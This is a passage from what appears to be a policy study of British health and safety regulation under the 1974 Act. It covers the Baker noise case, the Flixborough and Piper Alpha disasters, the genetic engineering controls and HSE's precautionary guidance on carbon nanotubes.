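Mrs Baker still lost. If safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, an employer can cite those standards in its defence. The majority held that a firm with average knowledge could rely on the 90-decibel code through the 1970s and most of the 1980s. A draft European directive with a lower limit became generally known in Britain only in 1988, and the majority allowed firms two more years to respond. The general duty therefore did not require these employers to act on noise below 90 decibels until 1 January 1990,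 when new noise regulations came into force anyway.

Two of the five judges, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, dissented. They thought that employers should have realised by 1976 that noise below 90 decibels could harm some workers, and that ear protectors were not unduly expensive. A British Standard published that year contained a method for estimating the risk. The Court of Appeal had thought that an average-sized knitting firm could have used it by early 1977, about thirteen years before the date the majority chose. The dissenters thought the official code had become a reason to ignore evidence that it was too lax.

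The court held two better-informed firms to a stricter standard, making them potentially liable from 1985. One belonged to Courtaulds, a large textile group that knew by 1983 that noise below 90 decibels could harm some workers, yet had opposed a stricter European limit on economic grounds. Expecting more of a firm that knows more seems right, but it also gives firms a reason not to investigate, since a firm that studies a hazard may become liable years before a competitor that does not. The duty to keep up with new knowledge limits this incentive, though it had little effect on the average knitting firm before 1988.

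*Baker* was a compensation case under an older Act, so it does not directly settle how criminal courts should apply the 1974 Act. But the qualifying words are the same, and Lord Mance used *Chargot* to support his view that safety is relative. He also called the Court of Appeal's demand for "at least a substantial disproportion" between cost and risk an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. He did not need to decide the point, but the remark casts some doubt on how far the courts would support HSE's insistence on gross disproportion.

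The history of noise limits also shows how long good practice can take to develop. People had known for well over a century that loud noise causes deafness, but a government committee concluded in 1963 that too little was known to make a law. Researchers then spent years measuring hearing loss in industrial workers, and their results, published in 1970, made the code of 1972 possible.

A new technology may have no code and no long record of use without mishap. An industry's early habits do not meet Swanwick's test, because nobody has followed them for long enough. The firm then has to rely on the calculation, which is least able to produce an answer in these cases.

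## Why were major hazards given extra controls after Flixborough?

In the early 1970s, companies were building chemical plants on a scale that nobody had much experience of running. On 1 June 1974 one of these plants exploded at Flixborough, near Scunthorpe, and killed 28 people. The Health and Safety at Work Bill was still before Parliament. It became law on 31 July, and its general duties took effect the following April. The employment secretary, Michael Foot, did not wait to see how those duties would work at large chemical plants. Four weeks after the explosion, he announced an expert committee to consider how to protect the people who worked in them or lived nearby.

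The controls introduced after Flixborough required operators to tell the regulator what hazardous substances they held and to explain in writing how they would prevent a disaster. Offshore operators eventually needed the regulator's acceptance before they could operate.

### How the plant exploded

The court of inquiry traced the explosion to a repair made two months earlier (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975). The plant's owner, Nypro, made a raw material for nylon. In 1972 it had expanded from 20,000 to 70,000 tons a year by adding a process that used cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol. The cyclohexane flowed through six reactors in a row, under pressure and at 155°C.

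On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found the fifth reactor leaking from a crack about six feet long. Managers met the next morning and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. They saw the connection as "a routine plumbing job". Only one person at the meeting was seriously worried about restarting before they knew why the reactor had cracked and whether the other five were sound. The post of works engineer was vacant, and nobody on site had the qualifications and authority to deal with an unfamiliar mechanical problem.

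The openings to be joined were 28 inches wide and at different heights, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches wide. Fitters welded three lengths of it into a dog-leg, bolted this between two flexible bellows and rested it on scaffolding poles. At working pressure, a thrust of about 38 tonnes acted on the bellows. Because the two ends were out of line, the thrust also twisted the assembly and pushed the bellows sideways, which they were not built to withstand.

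Nobody calculated these forces or consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which clearly warned against this arrangement. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Staff tested the pipe for leaks at 9 kg/cm², although the plant's safety valves would not open until the pressure reached 11 kg/cm². The court thought that a test to the British Standard would almost certainly have broken the pipe and prevented the disaster. The plant was running again by 1 April, four days after the meeting.

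The bypass held for two months. On 1 June, operators were restarting the plant after a short shutdown, and the pipe came under more severe heat and pressure than before, though no more than careful operators might allow. Nitrogen was scarce that day, which would have discouraged them from venting gas to lower the pressure, according to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*. Shortly before five o'clock, the bypass tore away. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* puts the release at 10 to 15 tonnes of cyclohexane, which turned to vapour at once because it was far above its normal boiling point. The cloud ignited and exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT.

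Eighteen of the 28 dead were in the control room. Another 36 people on the site were injured, and the police recorded 53 casualties outside it. The blast damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. It happened on a Saturday, when few people were at work, and fields surrounded the plant. The court had no doubt that the toll would have been much higher in a densely populated area.

The court found no evidence that Nypro had put production before safety. The company was "very safety conscious" and had a proper system for dealing with normal hazards. The managers failed to see that the bypass was dangerous, and the court thought their wish to restart quickly was largely to blame. A general duty would certainly have covered the bypass, and a firm that had ignored the relevant British Standard would have struggled to defend itself in court, but the same people would still have made the decision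 at the same meeting.

The law at the time did include a form of permissioning, in which local authorities licensed the storage of petroleum and similar liquids. Nypro was storing about 434,000 gallons of flammable liquids, but its licences covered only 8,500, or 2%. The unlicensed storage played no part in the disaster, but the court called such an ineffective system "clearly useless".

### Why a duty alone seemed too little

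The new Health and Safety Commission took charge of Foot's committee, which became the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. Its chairman was Bryan Harvey, a former Chief Inspector of Factories who had been warning about large chemical plants since the late 1960s. The committee reported in 1976, 1979 and 1984.

The committee's first difficulty was that disasters of this kind give very little warning. Minor injuries can show an employer that a machine needs a better guard, but the Flixborough bypass ran for two months without trouble before its failure destroyed the works. The court of inquiry had found nothing wrong with the plant's original design and thought such a combination of errors was very unlikely to recur. The committee, however, said in its 1976 report that many plants had become so large that "a critical first mistake can result in disaster" (quoted in Sirrs, 2016, *Health and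 Safety in the British Regulatory State, 1961–2001*).

A rule against the last accident does little to prevent the next, which will probably happen differently. The Scottish judge Lord Cullen (1996), in *The Development of Safety Legislation*, compared Flixborough with a Northumberland colliery where 204 miners suffocated in 1862 after a broken beam blocked the only shaft. Parliament responded by requiring every seam to have two outlets, which fully dealt with that danger. After Flixborough, a rule about dog-leg pipes would have done almost nothing to make the next chemical plant safer. Cullen concluded that the operators of such plants had to search systematically for whatever could go wrong.

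The regulator also did not know where the hazards were. In the 1970s no law required the operator of a large chemical plant to tell the inspectorate what it was doing. Jim McQuaid, later HSE's chief scientist, told Sirrs that regulators "didn't really know what was going on behind the factory fence". The general duty did not solve this, because it applied to employers without requiring them to report their hazards.

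The people at risk also included neighbours who had no say in how the plant was run. Section 3 of the 1974 Act gives them legal protection, but much of their danger depends on how close their houses are to the plant, which planning authorities and developers decide as well as the operator. Before the new regulations, planning authorities could consult the inspectorate about proposals for major hazards, or for building near them, but only under a voluntary arrangement (Pantony, 1982).

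Canvey Island in the Thames estuary had several oil, gas and chemical sites close together, and companies wanted to build a new refinery there. In a Commons debate a week and a half after ministers published the Flixborough report, an MP conceded that the licensing authority had carried out 17 inspections there in the past year (Hansard, 1975). But he argued that each site was a hazard however well its owner ran it, and that the neighbouring sites made each one more dangerous. A general duty fits this case poorly because it covers only each employer's own business, so nobody had a duty to add up the risks for the whole island.

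In 1976, HSE began estimating the probability of particular accidents, such as the failure of a storage tank, with help from specialists in nuclear safety. According to McQuaid, this was the first attempt to do so outside the nuclear and space industries. Until then, regulators had assumed that a well-designed and well-run plant would not fail.

In its 1979 report, the committee preferred "supervised self-regulation" to state licensing of every dangerous plant. The operator would work out its own precautions, and the regulator would check the reasoning behind them. Cullen explains that the committee thought strict licensing would shift responsibility from the operator to the licensing authority and discourage innovation.

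### Notification and safety reports

The first extra control was the Notification of Installations Handling Hazardous Substances Regulations 1982, which required anyone who held more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance to tell HSE. This very modest requirement took eight years from the explosion and six from the committee's recommendation, longer than the five-year average for new safety regulations that the Robens Committee had complained about. The government had published draft regulations in 1978, and in *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations (Notification and Survey)*, Barrell, an HSE official, was already planning how to apply them.

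Britain next planned to require sites with at least ten times the threshold quantity to survey their hazards and send HSE the results. *Major Hazards* (Williams, 1992), an account by an HSE official, explains that European law overtook this plan. In July 1976 a chemical reactor near Seveso in Italy had released a cloud containing dioxin. The cloud killed nobody directly, but it contaminated almost 2,000 hectares of land, and more than 70,000 animals died. In 1982 the European Community adopted a directive on major accident hazards, and British officials had a large influence on it.

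Britain implemented it with the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations, known as CIMAH, which a minister laid before Parliament in December 1984 (Hansard (1984)). Operators of the most hazardous sites had to write a safety report describing the substances they held, the accidents that could happen, the precautions against them and the system for managing all this. They also had to prepare an emergency plan for the site, give the county's emergency planners the information they needed for a plan outside it, and make sure neighbours knew what to do.

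An employer could previously have met its general duty without doing most of this, because the duty does not require a firm to describe its worst possible explosion to an inspector or to people living nearby. The emergency plans also reflect the limits of prevention. Williams notes that CIMAH allowed for a small risk of a devastating accident that would remain even after every reasonably practicable precaution.

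CIMAH was still a fairly weak form of permissioning. HSE did not formally accept or reject reports, but it could keep demanding improvements until it was satisfied with the information. It had no specific criteria for what counted as good enough. The reports were expensive for operators to write and for HSE to assess, and the directive applied only to certain sites to avoid overstretching regulators. Williams acknowledges that a major accident could therefore happen at a site outside its scope.

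It is also doubtful that a safety report would have prevented Flixborough. A report describes the plant as it normally runs, but Nypro designed, built and started using the bypass within four days. At best, HSE might have asked beforehand how Nypro checked its modifications and found that the company had nobody qualified to do so. The court of inquiry addressed the problem more directly by recommending that a competent person inspect and test any pressure system holding hazardous materials after a significant modification, before anyone used it again.

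The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) replaced CIMAH in 1999 to implement a second European directive. Williams, writing while governments were still negotiating the proposal, reported that it would require regulators to inspect sites to check whether the safety reports were accurate. It also cut the list of named substances from 178 to around 37 and relied more on general categories such as "toxic" and "highly flammable", so a new chemical would be covered as soon as it was classified. A rule with lists and thresholds can therefore also cover things its drafters never saw, provided that somebody tests them and puts them in the right category. A further version of COMAH in 2015 updated the categories to match newer European rules on classifying chemicals.

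### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

CIMAH did not apply to oil and gas platforms, although they also held large quantities of fuel close to many people, who had nowhere to run. On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea caught fire and exploded, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that the first leak probably began when one shift started a pump without knowing that another had removed the pump's safety valve for maintenance. As at Flixborough, the people running the plant did not realise that a temporary change had made it dangerous.

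The general duties of the 1974 Act had applied offshore since 1977, but the Department of Energy, rather than HSE, supervised offshore safety. Cullen recommended transferring this role to HSE and requiring a safety case for every installation. HSE took over in 1991.

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 go further than CIMAH in two ways. The operator may not run the installation until HSE has formally accepted its safety case, and it commits an offence if it does not then follow the procedures it has described. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". To win acceptance, the operator must show that its management system will secure compliance with the law, that it has proper arrangements for auditing that system, and that it has identified every major hazard and reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable.

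The second of these powers is particularly useful for a new technology that has no established good practice. The firm has to write down its own standard before it starts, and the inspector can hold the firm to it. If the firm thinks a safeguard is not worth its cost, it has to defend the estimates behind that judgement while there is still time to change the design. (Safety cases for AI, which some developers have begun to write, borrow this idea.)

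Cullen thought licensing was sometimes justified, as for nuclear sites, but saw the threat of withdrawing a licence as "a somewhat blunt instrument". When the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in the 1960s, revoking the licence had been the only sanction available for ignoring safety procedures. He also kept some prescriptive rules. Regulations made in 1989, before the safety case regime existed, required platforms to have emergency shutdown valves and specified where to put them. Cullen thought the right mixture of goal-setting and prescriptive rules depends on whether there is only one acceptable way to achieve a particular result.

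### What the accident record can show

Britain has not had another offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, and no accident at a British chemical plant since Flixborough in 1974 has killed as many people. This record is encouraging, but there are several reasons to interpret it cautiously.

The extra controls did not prevent the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire in December 2005. The depot was in COMAH's upper tier, so the regulator knew where the hazard was and the operator had to submit a safety report. But a gauge stuck, and a separate switch that should have cut off the supply did not work, so petrol overflowed from a storage tank. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and wrecking nearby buildings. Nobody died, probably because it was six o'clock on a Sunday morning.

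The explosion was also far more violent than experts had thought possible, and safety reports for such depots had generally treated a large fire as the worst case. In 1975 the Flixborough court had complained of "a marked scarcity of information" about when a cloud of vapour in the open air will explode, and that information was still scarce thirty years later. If neither the operator nor the regulator can imagine an accident, the operator will leave it out of the safety report and the regulator will not ask about it. In *Recommendations on land use*, the official investigation board (MIIB) also examined what people had built around the site. The board commissioned consultants to develop a way of planning around fuel depots that took more account of risk.

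The second reason for caution is statistical. Suppose that the chance of a disaster is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is roughly

3 ÷ *n*

which is called the 95% upper bound. From 1989 to 2025 there were 37 full years without another Piper Alpha. The bound is therefore about 0.08 a year, or one disaster every twelve years or so. The true figure may well be much lower, but the absence of disasters cannot show that it is. To bring the bound down to 1% a year would take 300 clean years.

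The clean record is also weak evidence about whether the reforms worked. Suppose that before 1988 there was one such disaster every 25 years on average, and that the reforms had no effect. There would still be a 22% chance of 37 years without a disaster. Including other countries with offshore industries would add more years of data, but under different laws and regulators.

Smaller events are more informative because there are more of them. Offshore operators have to report oil and gas leaks to HSE, and a real change in their number should show within a few years. But these counts depend on honest and consistent reporting, and they fall when old platforms close. Williams writes that people believed there had been "large scale under reporting" of major accidents during the first ten years of the Seveso directive, which would make it hard to judge CIMAH by its numbers. A fall in small leaks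 also does not prove that a catastrophe has become less likely, since Nypro handled its normal hazards well before the Flixborough explosion.

Even good data would leave the cause of any safety improvement uncertain. Within about four years of Piper Alpha, the industry had a new regulator, safety cases and compulsory shutdown valves. Any of these might have made platforms safer, as might the warning of the disaster itself. The strongest opinions in favour of the regime also come from people who helped create it, such as Cullen and HSE's own officials.

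### Did the framework adapt, or did the duty fall short?

Supporters of the 1974 Act can point to this history as proof that the framework adapts. Ministers could add requirements for notification and safety reports by regulation, and operators still chose their own precautions under CIMAH and the offshore rules. Myers also notes that the Robens Committee recommended "special arrangements" for large-scale hazards to the public in 1972, two years before Flixborough.

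Flixborough cannot fairly be counted as a failure of the general duty, because the duty was not yet in force. The explosion happened under the older system of detailed factory rules and storage licences. Piper Alpha is a better test, since the duty had applied there for eleven years. But it is still an imperfect test, because the Department of Energy may have been at fault rather than the law.

However, the framework adapted slowly, and mostly after people had died. By 1979 the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards had set out the reasons for supervising major hazards. Those reasons applied equally to offshore platforms and chemical works, yet offshore operators did not need safety cases until 1992. The Robens Committee had criticised this habit of legislating after disasters. Some of the pressure for onshore controls also came from Europe, although Britain had already been planning similar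 rules.

The 1974 Act was a good base on which to build stricter controls, but the Robens Committee, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards and Lord Cullen all judged that a general duty was not enough for major hazards. Chemical plants did not operate under the general duty alone for long, so nobody can say how much the extra controls have improved on it.

The extra controls also depended on someone having recognised the danger beforehand, because a chemical site has to notify HSE only when it holds a set tonnage of a listed substance or category. Nobody who designed the Flixborough works had considered that it might blow up in an instant. If the 1982 regulations had been in force, Nypro would have had to declare its cyclohexane, but only because officials had learned from other explosions that a cloud of such vapour can explode with devastating force.

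## How was genetic engineering regulated under the 1974 Act?

Biologists learned to join genes from different organisms in 1973, a year before the 1974 Act. In 1974, eleven leading microbiologists publicly warned that some of these experiments might be dangerous, and researchers paused them. One fear was that a common gut bacterium might pick up a harmful gene and spread it. No accident had occurred, and nobody knew whether the danger was real, but by August 1978 British law required laboratories to notify the authorities before starting this kind of work. Operators of chemical plants faced a similar requirement only after the Flixborough explosion.

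### From a warning to a duty to notify

The research councils quickly set up a working party under Lord Ashby. It concluded that genetic engineering research should continue under rigorous safeguards because of its likely benefits (Hansard, 1975). Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, criticises the working party's report as hasty. Most of the expert witnesses hoped to use the techniques but had not yet done so, and the working party overlooked the 1974 Act.

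A second working party, under Sir Robert Williams of the Public Health Laboratory Service, also consulted unions and employers. In 1976 it proposed a code of practice with four categories of laboratory containment, and a central group to examine each planned experiment. It wanted regulations under the 1974 Act requiring laboratories to submit their plans.

The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) began work at the end of that year. Besides its chairman, it had eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists, four members to represent the public and two to represent management. Shirley Williams, the education secretary, worried that if she appointed too many of the few scientists in the field, they would in effect regulate themselves. GMAG looked at the experiment, the laboratory and the training of its staff, then advised on a category. It expected to build up a kind of case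 law.

The regulations took longer, partly because genetic engineering was hard to define. The Health and Safety Commission's first draft covered anything "intended to alter, or likely to alter, the genetic constitution of any organism". Read literally, that included making yoghurt and having children. A duty to notify needs such a definition, unlike a general duty, which applies to all work.

Meanwhile, laboratories submitted their plans voluntarily. By February 1978, GMAG had received 102 proposals from 27 centres, some of them industrial. Four of the proposals needed the strictest containment and 31 needed the mildest.

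The regulations took effect on 1 August 1978 and required laboratories to notify both GMAG and HSE. They also extended the legal meaning of "work" to genetic manipulation by anyone, including research students, who were not employees. HSE had to inspect a laboratory before the laboratory began work in the two strictest categories. No regulation obliged laboratories to follow GMAG's advice, but a laboratory that ignored the advice and then had an accident would probably have had to explain that decision in court.

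Ministers saw notification as an addition to the general duties. John Grant, an employment minister, told the Commons that the Act already provided the means to protect people from hazards in using the products of genetic manipulation (Hansard, 1978). Shirley Williams thought it was too early to consider licensing laboratories without some experience of the new regulations (Hansard, *Genetic engineering and manipulation*).

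### Why the general duty was not left to work alone

Nobody knew whether genetic engineering carried no risk or could cause an epidemic, and employers had little good practice to copy. Many of the biologists entering the field had no training in handling dangerous germs, so the Williams working party insisted that they be trained.

A recent accident had shown what could happen if a germ escaped. A technician had caught smallpox at a London laboratory and infected visitors to the hospital ward. Russell thinks doctors identified the virus partly by luck. A new organism with unknown effects would have been harder to recognise.

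ASTMS, a union for scientific staff, lobbied for the central group and for seats on it. The union was more used to going to court after its members had been hurt, and saw a chance to prevent harm instead. The government also wanted a system that the public would trust.

Notification also allowed the research to resume. Neither working party seriously considered prolonging the pause, and the Department of Education and Science, which was in charge, existed partly to promote research. The system was therefore much more precautionary about how scientists did the work than about whether they should do it.

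### How a risk score replaced case-by-case judgement

In November 1978 GMAG published a different method in the journal *Nature* and invited comments. It later adopted the method, and revised guidelines came into force at the start of 1980. Assessors now gave each experiment a score:

risk value = access × expression × damage

Access was the probability that the organism would colonise a human body. Expression measured how actively the inserted gene would make its product, and damage measured how much harm that product could do. The factors were usually powers of ten, and the overall value determined the containment level.

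If, for illustration, all three factors were 10⁻³, the risk value would be 10⁻⁹. If the laboratory switched to a weakened bacterium that could hardly survive in the gut, access might fall to 10⁻⁹ and the risk value to 10⁻¹⁵, which could justify milder containment. Laboratories therefore had a reason to choose safer organisms, and assessors could revise one factor as evidence came in without changing the others.

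However, if nobody knows how harmful a protein is, the scheme's figure for damage is a guess. The scheme was designed mainly to show whether a foreign gene would make a familiar host more dangerous. The University of York tells its researchers that it is no longer sufficient, because in many cases it did not reliably indicate the right containment, especially for newer and more complex modifications.

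The authorities relaxed the controls in stages. By July 1980, GMAG was reviewing the new guidelines. A minister told MPs that any experiments affected by a change would remain subject to the 1974 Act (Hansard, 1980). The general duty therefore still applied when the authorities loosened the special controls. By 1984, according to Russell, it was accepted that the risks were somewhat smaller than scientists had first thought.

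The rules also expanded in some respects. Stewart reported in *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering* that HSE and the Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation, which succeeded GMAG, proposed extending them beyond laboratories and widening the definition.

### The present rules

*The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* divide work with micro-organisms into four classes. The laboratory classifies its own work, and HSE and ministers jointly check the classification when they receive a notification for class 2 or above.

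| Class | Risk | Before work starts | Examples of laboratory containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the premises once and wait for an acknowledgement | Protective clothing, easily cleaned benches, a steam steriliser on site |
| 2 | Low | Notify the work as well, and wait up to 45 days if the premises are new to this class | Restricted access, a biohazard sign, measures to limit airborne droplets |
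| 3 | Moderate | Obtain written consent, with a decision due in 90 days, or 45 at premises already notified for class 3 or 4 | A sealable, isolated laboratory, safety cabinets for infectious material, filters on outgoing air if the organism spreads by air |
| 4 | High | Obtain written consent on the same timetable | An airlock, a shower, a full change of clothes, filters on air in both directions |

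In 1978 even the lowest-risk experiments went to the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG). Today a laboratory that has notified the regulator of its premises can start new class 1 projects without notifying each one, although it must still assess the risk and take expert advice.

Suppose a researcher wants to add a gene for a glowing protein to the tuberculosis bacterium, to track the bacterium through infected cells. The bacterium causes a serious airborne disease and the glow adds no new danger, so the researcher starts from the risk of tuberculosis itself. The researcher then selects suitable precautions from the tables in the Regulations and finds the lowest containment level at which each one appears. Restricted access and a safety cabinet first appear at level 2, and a sealable laboratory and filters on outgoing air at level 3. The highest of these levels is 3, so the work is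 in class 3. The researcher must consult a genetic modification safety committee, obtain written consent and apply the level 3 measures.

The same gene in a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* would normally be class 1, because neither the bacterium nor the gene is likely to cause disease. If the gene made tuberculosis resistant to drugs, the researcher would have to count the loss of treatment as a harm in itself, and might need some level 4 precautions.

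The Regulations combine these prescriptive tables with a goal-setting duty on laboratories to reduce risks to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. A laboratory may omit a listed measure if its risk assessment shows that the measure is unnecessary or impracticable, but only with written agreement. This requirement is stricter than an Approved Code of Practice, which lets a firm depart from the code first and defend its choice later. The authorities can also stop a project at any time, and laboratories must report new information that significantly affects the risk.

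The regulations do not sort genetically modified plants and animals into classes, but laboratories must notify the regulator of work that makes one more dangerous to people than its parent. Since 2014, amendments have removed some references to European approvals and excluded precision-bred plants that companies release or sell in England under a 2023 Act.

### What the accident record can show

The two best-known escapes from British laboratories since 1974, at Birmingham and Pirbright, did not involve genetically modified organisms, but this offers only some reassurance about the safety of genetic modification. HSE received 1,117 notifications about such work between April 2002 and late 2007. Even if none of that work had harmed anyone, the 95% upper bound on the chance of harm would be about 1 in 370 for each notification. Laboratories must report accidents, but the Regulations define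 these as significant releases that present a hazard, so an unexplained fever might not be counted. If most of the organisms were harmless, the absence of recorded harm would also not show that the containment had worked.

In August 1978, smallpox broke out at Birmingham University. A photographer who worked there caught the disease and later died. Henry Bedson, who ran the smallpox laboratory, killed himself. The 1974 Act applied to the university, but the regulations on genetic manipulation, in force since the start of that month, did not cover smallpox. A separate expert body, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, was responsible for vetting the laboratory.

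Its inspector had visited in February 1976, when no smallpox work was under way. Russell recounts that he overlooked the lack of an airlock, a shower and changing facilities because he trusted Bedson's reputation, and spent most of the visit discussing smallpox in general. The World Health Organization (WHO) had told Bedson that it would stop supporting his work after 1978, so he hurried. WHO inspectors criticised the laboratory's safety procedures, but the organization let him continue until the deadline.

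Expert review had taken place, and it had failed. The government later added trade union representation to the pathogens group, partly following GMAG's example. GMAG dealt mostly with organisms that turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared, whereas smallpox was a known killer, so the comparison doesn't show that GMAG's broader membership made it safer.

Foot-and-mouth disease broke out in Surrey in August 2007, most likely because the virus had escaped from the Pirbright laboratory site. Early estimates put the cost above £100 million. The general duties of the 1974 Act protect people, but the virus harms livestock, and the main controls on it came from the Specified Animal Pathogens Order 1998, which required laboratories to have a licence from the environment department, Defra.

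This was a failure of permissioning. Defra's *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (2007), led by Sir Bill Callaghan, found that the Order did not require laboratories to assess their risks, and that Defra's only sanction was to withdraw a licence. Defra had doubts about biosecurity at the Institute for Animal Health at Pirbright, but responded by issuing shorter licences. Defra was also a major customer of the institute. When Merial, a vaccine company on the same site, wrote to Defra in 2004 about replacing drains, an official replied that it was "outwith my competence" to comment on the specification. Investigators later concluded that the virus had escaped through the drainage system.

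Callaghan's team proposed a single framework for human and animal pathogens by the end of 2008, with HSE as the regulator. Laboratories would have to assess their risks and apply a common set of containment measures, but could agree exceptions with HSE, as they already could for genetically modified organisms. The team did not want to keep licensing because it thought licences could lead laboratories to assume the regulator had taken responsibility for safety.

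Callaghan's review favoured HSE but was not wholly independent of it. Callaghan had chaired the Health and Safety Commission until that September, and the head of HSE's biological unit was on his team. But Iain Anderson's separate review of the outbreak also found weakness at Defra, calling its regime "insufficiently robust" for the risks on the site, as quoted in the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report*.

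HSE took over inspection and enforcement for specified animal pathogens in 2008, as its *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* explains. But the legal framework is still divided. The 2014 Regulations cover only genetic modification, and according to NetRegs' *Working with animal pathogens*, laboratories need a separate licence for specified animal pathogens.

### Whether the duty deserves the credit

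The 1974 Act was useful because ministers could add new controls under it. In the United States, officials found no existing statute that could apply research guidelines to everyone, so the guidelines bound only laboratories with federal funding. Britain could use the Act to regulate private firms as well. Even so, the regulations came four years after the scientists' warning. The voluntary system filled part of the gap, which was easier because there were only a few dozen laboratories and the field's own leaders had given the warning.

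The general duty alone might have been enough, since the hazard proved smaller than people had feared, but nobody could have known that in 1976. The pharmaceutical industry complained that having to disclose its plans put British researchers at a "grave disadvantage", though it acknowledged that GMAG replied quickly. This burden was modest compared with an unknown risk of an epidemic, and most of it was temporary.

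The case therefore supports early notification and expert review under an Act that allows both, with controls that loosen as knowledge improves. It gives little support to relying on a general duty alone, under which each laboratory would have chosen its own precautions and seen only its own results. GMAG could compare proposals from across the country, so it was much better placed to judge which precautions laboratories could safely drop.

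## How did the regulator treat carbon nanotubes before their hazards were known?

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder thousands of times thinner than a human hair. Some nanotubes are sixty times stronger than steel and six times lighter, and manufacturers were adding them to plastics and electronics before anyone knew what they might do to the lungs. They are one kind of manufactured nanomaterial, which has at least one dimension below about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).

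Ministers made special regulations for genetic engineering but never for nanotubes. HSE instead applied the 1974 Act and *The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002* (COSHH), which require employers to assess substances that could harm their workers and to prevent or adequately control exposure. HSE issued guidance telling laboratories and factories what precautions it expected. Nobody had to notify HSE or get its consent before starting work with nanotubes, so they are a more direct test of the general duty than genetic engineering.

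### Why a limit set by weight can miss the hazard

Exposure limits for dust usually state how much of it, by weight, a cubic metre of air may contain. Weight may be a poor guide to harm when the particles are very small. Suppose that a round particle 10,000 nanometres across breaks up into round particles 100 nanometres across. The total weight stays the same, but there are now

(10,000 ÷ 100)³ = 1,000,000

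particles, with 100 times as much surface in total. The University of Nottingham tells its researchers that surface area may help determine how toxic such particles are. If so, two clouds of dust could meet the same limit and do very different amounts of damage.

Shape may matter even more for nanotubes. Lung cells called macrophages swallow foreign particles and clear them away. In theory they can do this with fibres shorter than about 5,000 nanometres, according to the University of Cambridge, but longer, rigid fibres can stay in the lungs, as asbestos does.

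COSHH treats dust of any kind as hazardous once a cubic metre of air contains 4 milligrams of particles fine enough to reach the deep lung, averaged over eight hours. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency, recommended a limit for nanotubes of 1 microgram per cubic metre, which is 4,000 times lower. An employer who looked only at the British dust figure could have missed the danger. But COSHH also covers any other substance that creates a risk to health because of its properties and the way people use it. This wording was useful because it applied even if nobody had yet worked out a safe amount.

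### The evidence from mice

HSE commissioned an early review, *Nanoparticles*, from the Institute of Occupational Medicine. Aitken, Creely and Tran (2004) estimated that up to 2,000 people in universities and new companies might be inhaling nanoparticles at work, and found little evidence that anyone had properly assessed their exposure.

The most influential warning came four years later from the University of Edinburgh. In *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity*, Poland, Duffin, Kinloch and colleagues (2008) tested multi-walled nanotubes, which are tubes nested inside one another. Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. The researchers injected fibres into the abdomen because it has a similar lining that is much easier to reach.

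National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos* describes an experiment that compared four samples of nanotubes, two long and two short, with long and short asbestos fibres. The researchers washed out the exposed body cavity with salt solution and looked for immune cells and proteins that indicate inflammation. The long fibres, whether asbestos or nanotubes, caused inflammation and granulomas, small clumps of cells that form around material the body cannot clear. The short fibres caused little or no reaction, and neither did carbon black, a fine powder of ordinary carbon. Since the long and short nanotubes were both carbon, the result suggests that their shape caused the reaction.

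This was a serious warning, but it left much uncertain about the risk to people. Because the injection bypassed the lungs, the study could not show how many long fibres a worker would inhale, or whether they would reach the lining of the chest. The researchers had looked for early damage rather than cancer, and Science News' *Asbestos-like nanotubes* notes that the lesions they found are not specific to asbestos. Ken Donaldson, who led the research, told Chemistry World that scientists needed to study both toxicology and workers' exposure. Even so, Poland and colleagues urged "great caution" before companies marketed such products. Businesses had been investing on the assumption that nanotubes were no more hazardous than graphite.

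### What HSE told laboratories to do

HSE published an information sheet on nanotubes in March 2009, within ten months of the Edinburgh study. Nanowerk's *UK body cautions about carbon nanotubes* (2009) reproduces it. HSE called nanotubes "substances of very high concern" and warned that it might take enforcement action against anyone who worked with them without a proper COSHH assessment.

HSE preferred that people avoid using nanotubes. Those who could not were to use as little as possible, expose as few people as possible and keep the material damp so it was less likely to get into the air. The Health and Safety Executive for Northern Ireland, which enforces equivalent regulations, similarly recommends using nanomaterials in solutions or slurries.

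HSE wanted the equipment to enclose the process fully where possible. Otherwise, staff had to use a ducted fume cupboard or other effective extraction, each with a high-efficiency (HEPA) filter, for every task, including packing up the waste. Ordinary dust extraction might not be good enough. The University of Edinburgh explains in its safety rules that airborne nanoparticles behave rather like a gas and will escape through any leak. Masks were for emergencies and extra protection. Staff had to seal waste in two layers of polythene, and the Environment Agency preferred it to be burned in a high-temperature hazardous waste incinerator. Suppliers were to warn buyers, ideally with a label reading "Caution: substance not yet fully tested".

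The Edinburgh findings applied only to long, thin nanotubes, but HSE wanted these precautions for all nanotubes unless there was sound, documented evidence about the hazards of breathing them in. This avoided relying on the cost-benefit test, which is little use when the risk is so uncertain. It also gave firms that found the precautions too expensive a reason to pay for tests, which they would have had reason to avoid if they could treat untested materials as harmless.

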